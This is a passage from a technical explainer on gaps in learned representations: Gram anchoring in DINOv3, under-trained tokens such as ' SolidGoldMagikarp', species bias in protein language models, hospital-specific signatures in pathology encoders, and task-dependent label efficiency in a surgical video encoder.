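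This decline also hurt classifiers trained on the patch features, whereas the noise patterns mainly affect methods that compare features directly. Rescaling a fixed set of directions would therefore probably not fix the decline.

Siméoni and colleagues' solution, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the model as a guide to how similar the patches should be. For each image, they compare the similarities between all pairs of patches in the current model with those in the earlier one:

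$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of X_S is a patch feature from the current model, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains the earlier model's features. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the cosine similarity of every pair of patches, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the two models' similarities. If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier model and have 0.7 now, each of the pair's two entries in the matrix adds 0.25 to the loss. The features can still change, as long as their similarities stay about the same.

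Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million steps, and pixel labelling improved within the next 10,000. On ADE20K, the score rose from 50.3 without Gram anchoring to 53.6 with it, and to 55.7 when the earlier model processed images at twice the resolution, which gives smoother similarities. ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. The earlier model has to come from before the decline, and a model saved at a million steps gave worse results.

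Cuttano and colleagues suspect that Gram anchoring strengthens the position patterns in DINOv3, because they found much weaker ones in DINOv2. Gram anchoring cannot be the only cause, since iBOT and DINOv2 have patterns without it. Lin and colleagues tested smaller DINOv3 encoders that were trained without Gram anchoring. But these encoders learned from the 7-billion-parameter model, which did use it, so they may have inherited its effects. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes another way to reduce position effects, by changing how the network represents patch positions.

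The choice of earlier model also matters in smaller encoders. When Weng and colleagues used an earlier model trained without the patch-level loss as the guide, a medium-sized encoder became much better at matching patches between a crop and the full image. A larger encoder did not consistently improve at matching, but linear probes recovered more of each patch's colour and texture from the encoder's deeper layers.

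## Tokens and species that are rare in the training data

The noise patterns in DINOv2 and DINOv3 seem to come from the training loss, so training on more photographs of the same kind would probably not remove them. Other gaps come from the data. Some tokens, proteins and other inputs are so rare in a training set that the model learns little about them, and errors on them hardly affect the overall loss.

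### How little a rare group affects the loss

Training minimises the average loss over all examples. If group g makes up a fraction π of the data, the average is

$$L = \sum_g \pi_g L_g$$

where L_g is the average loss within that group. Suppose that one group makes up 0.1% of the data, and that the model's loss on it falls from 4 nats to 2. The average loss falls by 0.001 × 2, or only 0.002 nats. The group could be a species, a hospital or an unusual pattern in a time series.

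This is a large improvement for the group. A loss of 4 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1.8% for the correct answer, and a loss of 2 nats to about 13.5%. But the average loss would fall just as much if the loss on everything else fell by 0.002 nats, which would multiply the probability of the correct answer by only 1.002.

A model with enough capacity can improve on both common and rare tokens or species, so rarity in the training data doesn't guarantee a gap in what the model learns. But because the rare ones make up a small share of the data, nobody could find such a gap by watching the average loss.

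### Tokens that a language model has hardly seen

The extreme case is a token in a language model's vocabulary that never occurs in its training text. This can happen because engineers usually build the vocabulary first, with a separate program called a tokenizer. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. If a username appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's data, it can become a single token, even if the model's training data leaves out the website where it appeared.

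Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, discovered such tokens by accident while grouping the token embeddings of GPT models and looking up the token closest to the centre of each group. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two strings, it replied "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second.

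Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and a second test with ChatGPT reduced the list to 374. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group includes "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". A model may see that token often, but almost always after "we".

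Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the weird tokens came from web pages, such as Reddit threads and game logs, that were mostly left out of the models' training data. They couldn't check this against the data, and they had no good explanation for why the tokens were near the centre of the embeddings.

### What training does to an unseen token

The next-token loss accounts for much of this behaviour. After reading some text, the network produces a list of numbers, h. Each token v in the vocabulary has an output vector w_v, and the model turns the products of these vectors with h into probabilities:

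$$p_v = \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

where y is the token that actually comes next. The gradient for an output vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y])\,h$$

The bracketed term is 1 if v is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Training moves each vector against its gradient, so it pulls the correct token's output vector towards h and pushes every other token's vector away. A token that never occurs in the training text is never correct, so training only pushes its vector away. Each push is small, since p_v is about 0.00002 if 50,000 tokens are equally likely, but a push happens at every position in the text. The pushes shrink as the token's probability approaches zero.

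The model also has an input vector for each token, which it uses when the token appears in the input text. If a token never appears during training, its input vector is never used, so its gradient is exactly zero. Only weight decay can change the vector, by shrinking all weights slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, the vector keeps about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it stays at its random starting value, which the rest of the network was never trained to use.

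Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same vector for a token's input and output. Training updates to the output vector therefore also change the input vector. For unseen tokens, these updates contain no information about what the token means and are similar from one token to the next, so the tokens' vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. This may be part of why Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd tokens clustered together.

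### Finding under-trained tokens

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) use these effects to detect under-trained tokens. For models with separate input and output vectors, they look for the shortest input vectors. For models with tied embeddings, they average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as byte values that never occur in standard text, and look for tokens whose vectors have a high cosine similarity to this average.

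"Fishing for Magikarp" tests the 2% of tokens that look most likely to be under-trained, using repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. The method leaves out tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that contain only part of a character.

The training data of OLMo, an open language model, is public, so the measures could be compared directly with how often each token occurred in training, and they matched closely. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed to reach the 1% threshold. They had already found 175 of these by testing only the most suspicious 2%.

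They found under-trained tokens in all 24 models they tested, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |
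| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's leads to under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the dataset used to build it. Similarly, GPT-2's tokenizer has three times as many under-trained tokens in GPT-J as in GPT-2 XL.

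The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because over 80% of the tokens tested were under-trained and there were probably more beyond the 2% cut-off. The count also depends on the model, since the two Gemma models share a tokenizer but their counts differ by a factor of four.

A single document can create a useless token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one file that repeats a string of dummy Latin text. Byte-pair encoding also produces rare tokens because it keeps the intermediate pieces of long ones. Once " TheNitromeFan" is a token, " TheNitrome" remains in the vocabulary but rarely occurs by itself.

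These counts are for models from 2024 or earlier and don't apply to current ones. Some candidate tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models. GPT-4o had a new tokenizer and new problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Each new tokenizer therefore needs its own test, which outsiders can run in full only if the developer publishes the weights.

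Under-trained tokens are fairly easy to prevent. Land and Bartolo recommend training the tokenizer on data that represents the model's training data, preparing both datasets the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Removing a bad token from the vocabulary before training does little harm, because the tokenizer can still encode the same string with smaller tokens.

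### Species bias in protein models

Most rare inputs, such as proteins from little-studied organisms, are harder to handle because they can't be spelled with more common parts. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so researchers can write it as a string of letters. Protein language models train on millions of these strings by masked or next-token prediction.

Biologists use such a model's likelihoods as a rough measure of fitness, meaning how well a protein does its job or how stable it is. For a masked model, the usual score for a protein x with n amino acids is

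$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \text{the other amino acids})$$

A score of −1.4 means the model gives the correct amino acid a geometric mean probability of about 25%. Giving all 20 amino acids equal probability would score −3.0. Researchers judge a mutation by comparing the model's probabilities for the new and original amino acids at that position.

Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that these likelihoods also depend on the species. They gave each species an Elo rating, as used in chess. Each match compares two species' versions of the same protein, and the species whose version has the higher likelihood wins. On the usual scale, a species rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. If species made no difference, the ratings would all be about equal.

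According to a summary by the research group Valence Labs, species identity explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in the likelihoods that models assigned to protein sequences, depending on the model, after adjusting for the type of protein. Ding and Steinhardt attribute much of this species bias to the uneven number of sequences per species in protein databases.

Counting only a species' own sequences doesn't quite show this, because related species have similar proteins. A monkey species with ten sequences in the database also benefits from the thousands of human ones. Ding and Steinhardt therefore also counted other species' sequences, giving less weight to those from more distantly related species. These adjusted counts explained considerably more of the bias.

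The bias matters for design because a program that searches for high-likelihood proteins may move towards those typical of common species instead of those that function better. For example, if it starts with an enzyme from a hot-spring microbe and the model assigns higher likelihood to the amino acids in the version from *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, the program may replace the ones that keep the enzyme stable in heat. Ding and Steinhardt found that the bias can harm attempts to improve heat stability. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) note in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* that when designs started from species with low likelihoods, they often drifted back to over-represented relatives.

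*Decoding the physicochemical basis of taxonomy preferences in protein design models* (2025), a later comparison of six kinds of model, suggests that the type of input matters. It reports that, after adjusting for measurable properties of the proteins, species and their relationships still explained 19–25% of the variation in sequence-only models, but under 3% in models that also receive the protein's three-dimensional structure. The latter are instead biased towards compact and stable proteins, which are easier to study in the laboratory and so more common among known structures.

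Models that generate text about proteins can have a similar problem. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a language model trained to state a protein's function from its sequence. Its errors were biased towards organisms well represented in the training data, especially humans. Many of its wrong answers were fluent descriptions of an unrelated protein, so only an expert or a second method could identify them as wrong.

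### When a higher likelihood makes predictions worse

Gordon and colleagues found that raising the likelihood a model assigns to neglected proteins helps only up to a point. They used 217 deep mutational scans, experiments in which a laboratory makes many mutants of one protein and measures how well each works. They checked how closely each model's ranking of the mutants matched the measurements.

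The models did worse on proteins with a low likelihood, and the largest ones also did worse on proteins with a very high likelihood. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, that performance declines beyond a certain model size. They explain that at either extreme of protein likelihood, a model gives nearly all mutations uniformly low or uniformly high likelihoods, so the likelihoods don't distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones.

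Gordon and colleagues further trained the model on the 1,000 known sequences most similar to each protein, without measurements of function. Doing this for every protein lowered the average correlation with the experiments from 0.439 to 0.398, but doing it only for proteins that scored below −1.4 raised the correlation to 0.462.

The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the cut-off of −1.4 was chosen from 11 candidates using the same 217 experiments. The method also produces a separate copy of the model for each protein, which is less convenient than sharing one model. Still, the contrast between the two results is a good reason to measure the likelihood the model assigns to a group before training it further on that group.

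In *From Likelihood to Fitness*, Pugh and colleagues (2025) instead correct a trained model's scores without retraining it. Their method aims to average out genetic drift, the random changes that accumulate in a species whether or not they are useful. It improved predictions for models of all sizes tested. With the correction, the largest models became the most accurate, so at least part of their earlier disadvantage came from how researchers interpreted the likelihoods.

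### What the embeddings still contain

An embedding can contain information about a protein even when the model gives that protein a low likelihood. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) examined viral proteins, which are under-represented in the training data of the widely used ESM models. The main direction in the embedding space ran from well-modelled cellular proteins, through viral ones, to shuffled and random sequences. Larger models shortened the distance, but by amounts that varied between virus families.

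Even so, a linear classifier using the embeddings separated viral proteins from the rest better than the model's likelihoods or simple sequence features would allow. The embeddings therefore contain information specific to viruses that the likelihoods do not show. But recognising that a protein is viral is much easier than distinguishing the functions of different viral proteins, and this result does not show whether the embeddings support the harder task.

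Information about species can also inflate test scores. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (2025) proposes that this happens when models predict which proteins interact. If the interacting pairs in a dataset tend to come from more closely related species than the other pairs, a classifier can score well by recognising how related the species are. It would fail on pairs from a single species, which lack that clue.

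### Imbalance hurts supervised learning more

Self-supervised learning may still cope with uneven data better than the usual alternative. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) compared image encoders trained with and without labels, on datasets where the classes were either equally common or not. The total number of images, n, stayed the same. The paper measures the relative loss in accuracy as

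$$\Delta(n,r) = \frac{A(n,1) - A(n,r)}{A(n,1)}$$

where A is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the encoder, r describes the imbalance, and r = 1 means that the classes are balanced. If accuracy drops from 80% to 76%, for example, Δ is 5%.

Accuracy dropped less for self-supervised encoders in every configuration, both on the kind of images used in training and on other kinds. A plausible reason is that self-supervised encoders tend to keep more of the features that vary within common classes, and some of those features also help with rare classes.

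The result is about how much accuracy falls, not how high it is. With enough training images, the supervised encoders were still more accurate on familiar kinds of images, while the self-supervised ones did better on unfamiliar ones. An encoder could also fail badly on a single class without changing these averages much.

Rare classes of photographs also have an advantage over unseen tokens, because they share shapes, colours and textures with common classes. Each token has its own input vector, so nothing the model learns about "goldfish" changes the vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp". Proteins fall in between. They share amino acids and many structural patterns, but their likelihoods still differ greatly between species. The 2021 result is therefore reassuring for inputs that resemble common ones, but it is little evidence about other inputs.

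### What rebalancing costs

The obvious fix is to show the model more of the rare group. Suppose a dataset has 10 million examples, of which 10,000 (0.1%) belong to a rare group, and a programmer raises the group's share of training to 10%. Reducing the loss on the group from 4 nats to 2 would then lower the average training loss by 0.2 nats instead of 0.002.

Repeating the rare examples would balance the data, but over 10 million training steps of one example each, the model would train on each rare example about 100 times. It could memorise them without learning much about the group as a whole. Discarding common examples avoids the repetition but leaves only 100,000 examples, 1% of the original data. A milder adjustment would repeat or discard fewer examples, but would also leave the data less balanced.

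Collecting new data is better when possible. *TemBERTure* (2024) describes a labelled dataset for training a model to recognise heat-stable proteins. It began with 44,000 sequences from heat-loving organisms and 4.3 million from others. The researchers added 0.9 million sequences from heat-loving organisms in another database, grouped similar sequences together, and ended with 300,000 of each kind. Balancing the two classes meant leaving out most of the sequences from ordinary organisms, although many of these were probably near-duplicates.

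The new sequences came mostly from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), which created a different imbalance. A model could have learned to recognise bacteria instead of heat stability, so the researchers added closely matching proteins from bacteria that live at lower temperatures.

Deciding what to balance is also difficult. A review, *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* (2025), lists reweighting and adding metagenomic sequences, which come from whole environmental samples, among the common fixes. Giving every species equal weight would treat near-identical relatives as independent data points, a problem that Arcadia Science, a biotechnology company, raised in a 2025 article on large biological models. Ding and Steinhardt's adjusted counts are a more sensible basis for balancing because they distinguish a species with few sequences and no close relatives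 in the database from one whose relatives are already well covered.

For most shared encoders, a reasonable approach is to rebalance moderately for groups the encoder is known to serve badly, then test it on those groups separately. Reweighting can't help a group with no examples, because it only changes how much existing examples count.

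## Medical image encoders, hospital differences and the limits of more labels

Hospitals are among the groups for which encoders need separate tests. Two hospitals can prepare slides of the same kind of tumour so differently that an encoder gives the slides quite different embeddings. A classifier built on that encoder may then work well at one hospital and badly at the other.

To make a slide, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans it. Each step varies between laboratories, so one hospital's slides differ slightly from another's in colour and sharpness. The differences shared by a hospital's slides are known as a hospital signature. Software then cuts the scan into square tiles, and the encoder produces an embedding for each tile.

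Self-supervised training can easily preserve this signature. An encoder can match two crops of one slide by the stain and scanner effects they share, much as it could use a frame number printed on a wildlife photograph. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, similarly explain that self-supervised learning rewards recurring structure, whether biological or technical.

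### Counting a tile's neighbours

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that tests how strongly encoders respond to hospital differences. Its robustness index looks at which tiles have the most similar embeddings. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Number |
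|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 2 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 3 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 1 |

The first and last rows don't help to show whether biology or the hospital matters more, because those neighbours share both with the tile or neither. The index therefore uses only the two middle rows, which gives 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. For a whole dataset, it adds up the counts for every tile i:

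$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same hospital. The index is 1 if all the counted neighbours share the class and 0 if they all share the hospital. With two equally common classes and two equally common hospitals, random embeddings would score about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 doesn't show that an encoder represents tumours well.

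*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) uses an earlier version of the index, which divides the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital. In the example, this is 6/7, or 0.86. The ratio has no upper limit, and it rises above 1 exactly when the newer index would rise above 0.5 for the same neighbours.

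### Which encoders group slides by hospital

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public pathology encoders on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types from five centres. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. For every encoder, a linear classifier identified the centre more accurately than the cancer type. With Phikon-v2, its accuracy was 99.3% for the centre and 83.0% for the cancer type.

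That 83.0% was the highest cancer-type accuracy of any encoder tested, despite Phikon-v2's low ratio. Part of that accuracy may come from recognising which centre a slide came from. One centre supplied only breast, colon and lung samples, so recognising its slides rules out two of the five cancer types.

The errors were also linked to the centres. For the two cancer types that all five centres had supplied, De Jong and colleagues examined the neighbours that led to each misclassification. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

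PathoROB extended the comparison to 20 encoders, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 encoders. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer. Encoders with more training data tended to score higher (correlation of 0.692). BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the project, reported in its 2026 announcement of the journal version that the hospital could be identified from the encoders' features with 88–98% accuracy.

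The index can leave out most of the data. On Camelyon, a PathoROB dataset of tumour and normal tissue, it uses each tile's 11 nearest neighbours and excludes tiles with no informative neighbours among them. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of the tiles contributed to the score, depending on the encoder, so two encoders' scores could describe different tiles.

Their alternative, CRoMa, searches further out until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind, then compares the average distances:

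$$\mathrm{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}$$

If a tumour tile is on average 0.2 away from tumour tiles from other hospitals and 0.3 away from healthy tiles from its own hospital, its margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is Virchow2's median on Camelyon. A negative margin means the hospital outweighs the biology for that tile. The table gives results for seven of the 20 pathology encoders and for a DINOv2 encoder trained on everyday images. The two accuracy columns come from a vote among each tile's nearest neighbours.

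| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Hospital | Robustness index | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 99.3% |
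| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 34.5% |

Hibou-L recognises tumours 97.1% of the time, even though the hospital affects its output more than the biology does for nearly every tile. This is possible because a tumour tile's nearest neighbours are mostly tumour tiles from the same hospital. A new hospital has no tiles in the training set, so its slides would lack these matches. The encoder's output contains the biological information, but the stronger hospital signal interferes with it, as the position patterns do in DINOv3.

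DINOv2-B was the worst at recognising tumours but had a higher robustness index than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on slides seems to have added information about both the tissue and the hospital to many encoders' representations.

CRoMa ranked the encoders in almost the same order as the index (a correlation of 0.95), so it makes little difference to the choice of encoder. It adds a score for each tile, called the margin, and every encoder had some tiles with negative margins. But calculating the margin requires knowing the tile's diagnosis, so it cannot serve as a reliability score for a new patient's slide.

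### When the hospital predicts the disease

A hospital signature is most harmful when it helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. For example, a cancer centre might supply most of the tumour slides and a general hospital most of the healthy ones. A classifier trained on these slides can score well by recognising the hospital, but then misclassify a healthy slide from the cancer centre.

Grisi and colleagues measured this with a test from PathoROB. They trained linear classifiers on increasingly skewed samples, starting with no link between hospital and diagnosis and ending with a perfect one. Encoders with higher CRoMa margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets when the test slides came from hospitals in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from other hospitals.

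They also used 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres to test four encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide. They measured the loss as a share of the classifier's original advantage over guessing, summarised over the range of skews. At hospitals in the training data, the loss was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. If guessing gave 50% accuracy, a 24.5% loss would lower a classifier's accuracy from 90% to about 80%.

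At other hospitals, MOOZY improved by 4.8% and the other three lost between 8.3% and 12.6%. These figures are harder to interpret because a new hospital differs in other ways besides the broken link between hospital and diagnosis. Prov-GigaPath also started at only 54.8% there, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

BIFOLD describes one error from the PathoROB study in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal. The tile came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

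These errors were all measured in research datasets, and the strongest effects came from samples that researchers had skewed on purpose. None is a documented misdiagnosis of a patient. It is reasonable to predict that patients would be harmed if a hospital used such a classifier without checking it, but how often would depend on how skewed the training data was and whether a pathologist reviewed the results.

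A change of scanner could also cause harm without an obvious drop in accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of the same slides scanned on different machines. The area under the ROC curve stayed largely stable, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted. If a hospital orders a further test for anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, a patient who scores 55% on one scanner and 45% on another would get the test only with the first. This effect on care is a prediction based on the measured shift in calibration.

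### Removing the hospital signature

Some corrections leave the encoder unchanged. Stain normalisation recolours slides to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings to reduce differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, some loss of accuracy between hospitals remained even when Kömen's team combined both methods.

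Fine-tuning the encoder is another option. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 and reported no loss of performance on other tasks. But as of September 2026, their preprint did not describe the training method, so others could not reproduce the result.

SPECTRA, the method in the paper on stain and scanner bias, has public code and uses a dataset called PLISM. To make PLISM, researchers stained slices of the same tissue samples in 13 ways and scanned each slide on seven scanners. Each step of SPECTRA uses two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations in the tissue. The encoder has to match a tile from the first combination to the tile from the same location among the 900 from the second. Because all 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner,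 the encoder has to rely on the tissue to find the match.

The table shows the robustness index before and after this training, and the area under the ROC curve on 38 slide-classification tasks from CPTAC, a separate collection of tumour slides.

| Encoder | Robustness index | Area under the ROC curve, CPTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
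| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.661 → 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The other three encoders tested also improved on both measures. The gains on CPTAC are much smaller, but they are better evidence because the researchers used the robustness index to decide which saved version of each encoder to keep.

The correction may also have removed useful information. On one set of tissue-classification tests from TCGA, a large public collection of cancer data, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The encoders may have stopped using hospital signatures that had inflated their scores, or they may have lost biological detail. The experiments can't show which. The second explanation is plausible because tiles with different stains came from neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells. Training the encoder to match them could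 make it ignore real differences between cells. Calibration also got worse for four of the seven encoders.

De Jong and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Hospitals treat different patients, so some medically relevant features probably correlate with the hospital, and removing all information about the hospital could also remove part of those features.

### Checking a pathology system at a new hospital

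A high robustness index is a good reason to shortlist an encoder, but it is measured on other hospitals' slides. Grisi and colleagues say their measure does not replace external validation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), another comparison of pathology encoders, found that accuracy fell and became more variable when the test data no longer resembled the training data. A single-centre study, such as the leukaemia test, cannot measure this effect.

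The new hospital therefore needs its own labelled slides, including both diseased and healthy tissue. If every local test slide shows cancer, the test cannot detect a classifier that labels everything from that hospital as cancerous. The number of patients matters more than the number of tiles. If the system misses none of 100 patients with cancer, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Scanning some of the slides on two machines would help separate scanner effects from differences between patients. The hospital should also check the predicted probabilities as well as the final labels.

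### A surgical encoder with few labels

Collecting labels is also a problem in surgery, where an expert may have to mark instruments, organs and actions throughout a video. Self-supervised learning should reduce this work, but how much depends on the task.

Florian Philipp Stilz and colleagues measured this with SURGE, a surgical encoder, in *A Surgical Foundation Model Reveals Task-Dependent Label Efficiency* (described in Maier, 2026, *Where More Labels Stop Helping*). They started from DINOv3 and continued its self-supervised training on more than 30 million frames, sampled at one frame per second from over 8,000 hours of surgical video covering 132 procedures. Stilz and colleagues say they excluded the test data, but some of the video is private, so outsiders cannot reproduce the training or fully check what it included.

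They then froze the encoder and trained linear probes on fifteen benchmarks in five task categories, increasing the number of labelled videos from one to the full training set. The resulting label-efficiency curve shows how the score changes with the number of labelled videos.

Averaged over the benchmarks, the smaller of two SURGE models had an F1 score of 69.40, with a 95% interval of 63.30 to 75.85. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into one number. The strongest competing model scored 63.63 and the larger SURGE model 72.23. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these results for the larger model show:

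| Task | Score with one labelled video | Effect of more videos |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the parts of a prostate-surgery scene | 76.68% average overlap | Almost none, up to eight videos |
| Recognising the phases of a gastric bypass | 74.04% F1 | A plateau |
| Naming the instrument, action and target in prostate surgery | 20.30 mean average precision | About 38 with fourteen videos |

On the first two tasks, adding more labels soon stopped helping. On the third, the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of videos doubled. Going from one video to fourteen takes about 3.8 doublings, so each doubling added about 4.6 points. If this continued, gaining another 4.6 points would require fourteen more videos.

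Progress was also slow on the Critical View of Safety, a check surgeons make before they cut during gallbladder removal, to avoid injuring the bile duct. Stilz and colleagues call the difference between the two groups of tasks a reasoning gap and recommend spending the annotation budget on the harder tasks.

Maier suggests a simpler explanation, that the harder tasks also have denser and more structured labels. Coverage could matter too. If a combination of instrument, action and target appears in one video in ten, one labelled video has a 10% chance of including it, while fourteen have a 77% chance. The score would then rise with more videos even if the combination were easy to recognise after one example.

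*SurgWorld* (2026) reports a related result for another surgical model. With 10% of the labels in Cholec80, a dataset for recognising the phases of surgery, the model was more accurate than competing methods trained on all of them. This supports the idea that phase recognition needs few labels. But the comparison is between different models, so SurgWorld itself might still improve with the other 90%.

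### How to read a plateau

If accuracy stops improving as labels are added to a classifier on a frozen encoder, the encoder's output may lack information the task requires. Suppose an encoder gives frames from two surgical phases the same embedding in 20% of cases, and both phases are equally likely. The classifier can only guess on those frames, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however many labels it is trained on.

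Other problems can produce the same 90%. If the encoder is perfect but the frames look identical in 20% of cases, the best possible accuracy is also 90%. If every frame is clear but 10% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right would still score 90%. Changing the experiment can help separate these explanations.

| Possible cause of the plateau | Change that should raise the score |
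|---|---|
| The encoder's output lacks the information | Retrain the encoder or use a different one |
| The classifier is too simple to extract it | Train a more flexible classifier on the same frozen features |
| The test labels contain errors | Ask several experts to relabel the test set |
| A single frame does not show the answer | Give the model more frames |
| The added videos closely resemble the first | Add videos from other surgeons and hospitals |

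Stilz and colleagues trained more of the encoder on the labelled videos. According to Maier, scores rose by 6.4 points on the Endoscapes benchmark and by 15.5 points on naming instruments, actions and targets in CholecT50. The frozen features or the linear probe must therefore have been limiting the scores, though this experiment can't show which.

However, tasks that had levelled off with the frozen encoder still levelled off when the encoder could change, so missing information in the frozen features is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still explain the plateau in some tasks, because a few labelled videos may not be enough to teach an encoder a new feature. The plateau at 76.68% could also reflect disagreement about where one organ ends and another begins.

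Scores that rise with more labels can be better evidence about a frozen encoder than scores that stay flat. The encoder's features do not change as labels are added, so the rise from 20.30 to about 38 must come from a classifier that makes better use of information already in those features. The low scores on this task do not by themselves show that the encoder missed what the surgeon was doing.

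A flat curve shows only that more videos from the benchmark's training set did not improve results on its test set. Another hospital may have different cameras, instruments and surgical habits, so a few labelled videos from there could still help. The first of those videos should go into a local test set, because without one the hospital cannot tell whether it needs more labels.

The low scores on harder tasks are measured results, but harm to patients is again a prediction. A system that wrongly reported a safe view during gallbladder removal could contribute to a bile duct injury if the surgeon relied on it. Benchmarks do not measure how surgeons respond to the system, so finding out how often this would happen would require a supervised trial in operating rooms.

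## Finding badly represented inputs before deployment

A hospital that tests an encoder on its own slides already suspects that slides differ between hospitals, and tests for rotation, counting and rare species also start from a suspected gap. To find gaps that nobody suspects, researchers can check whether an input's embedding is stable, look for what a system's errors have in common, or test a model on a broad list of simple skills.

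### Comparing neighbours instead of coordinates

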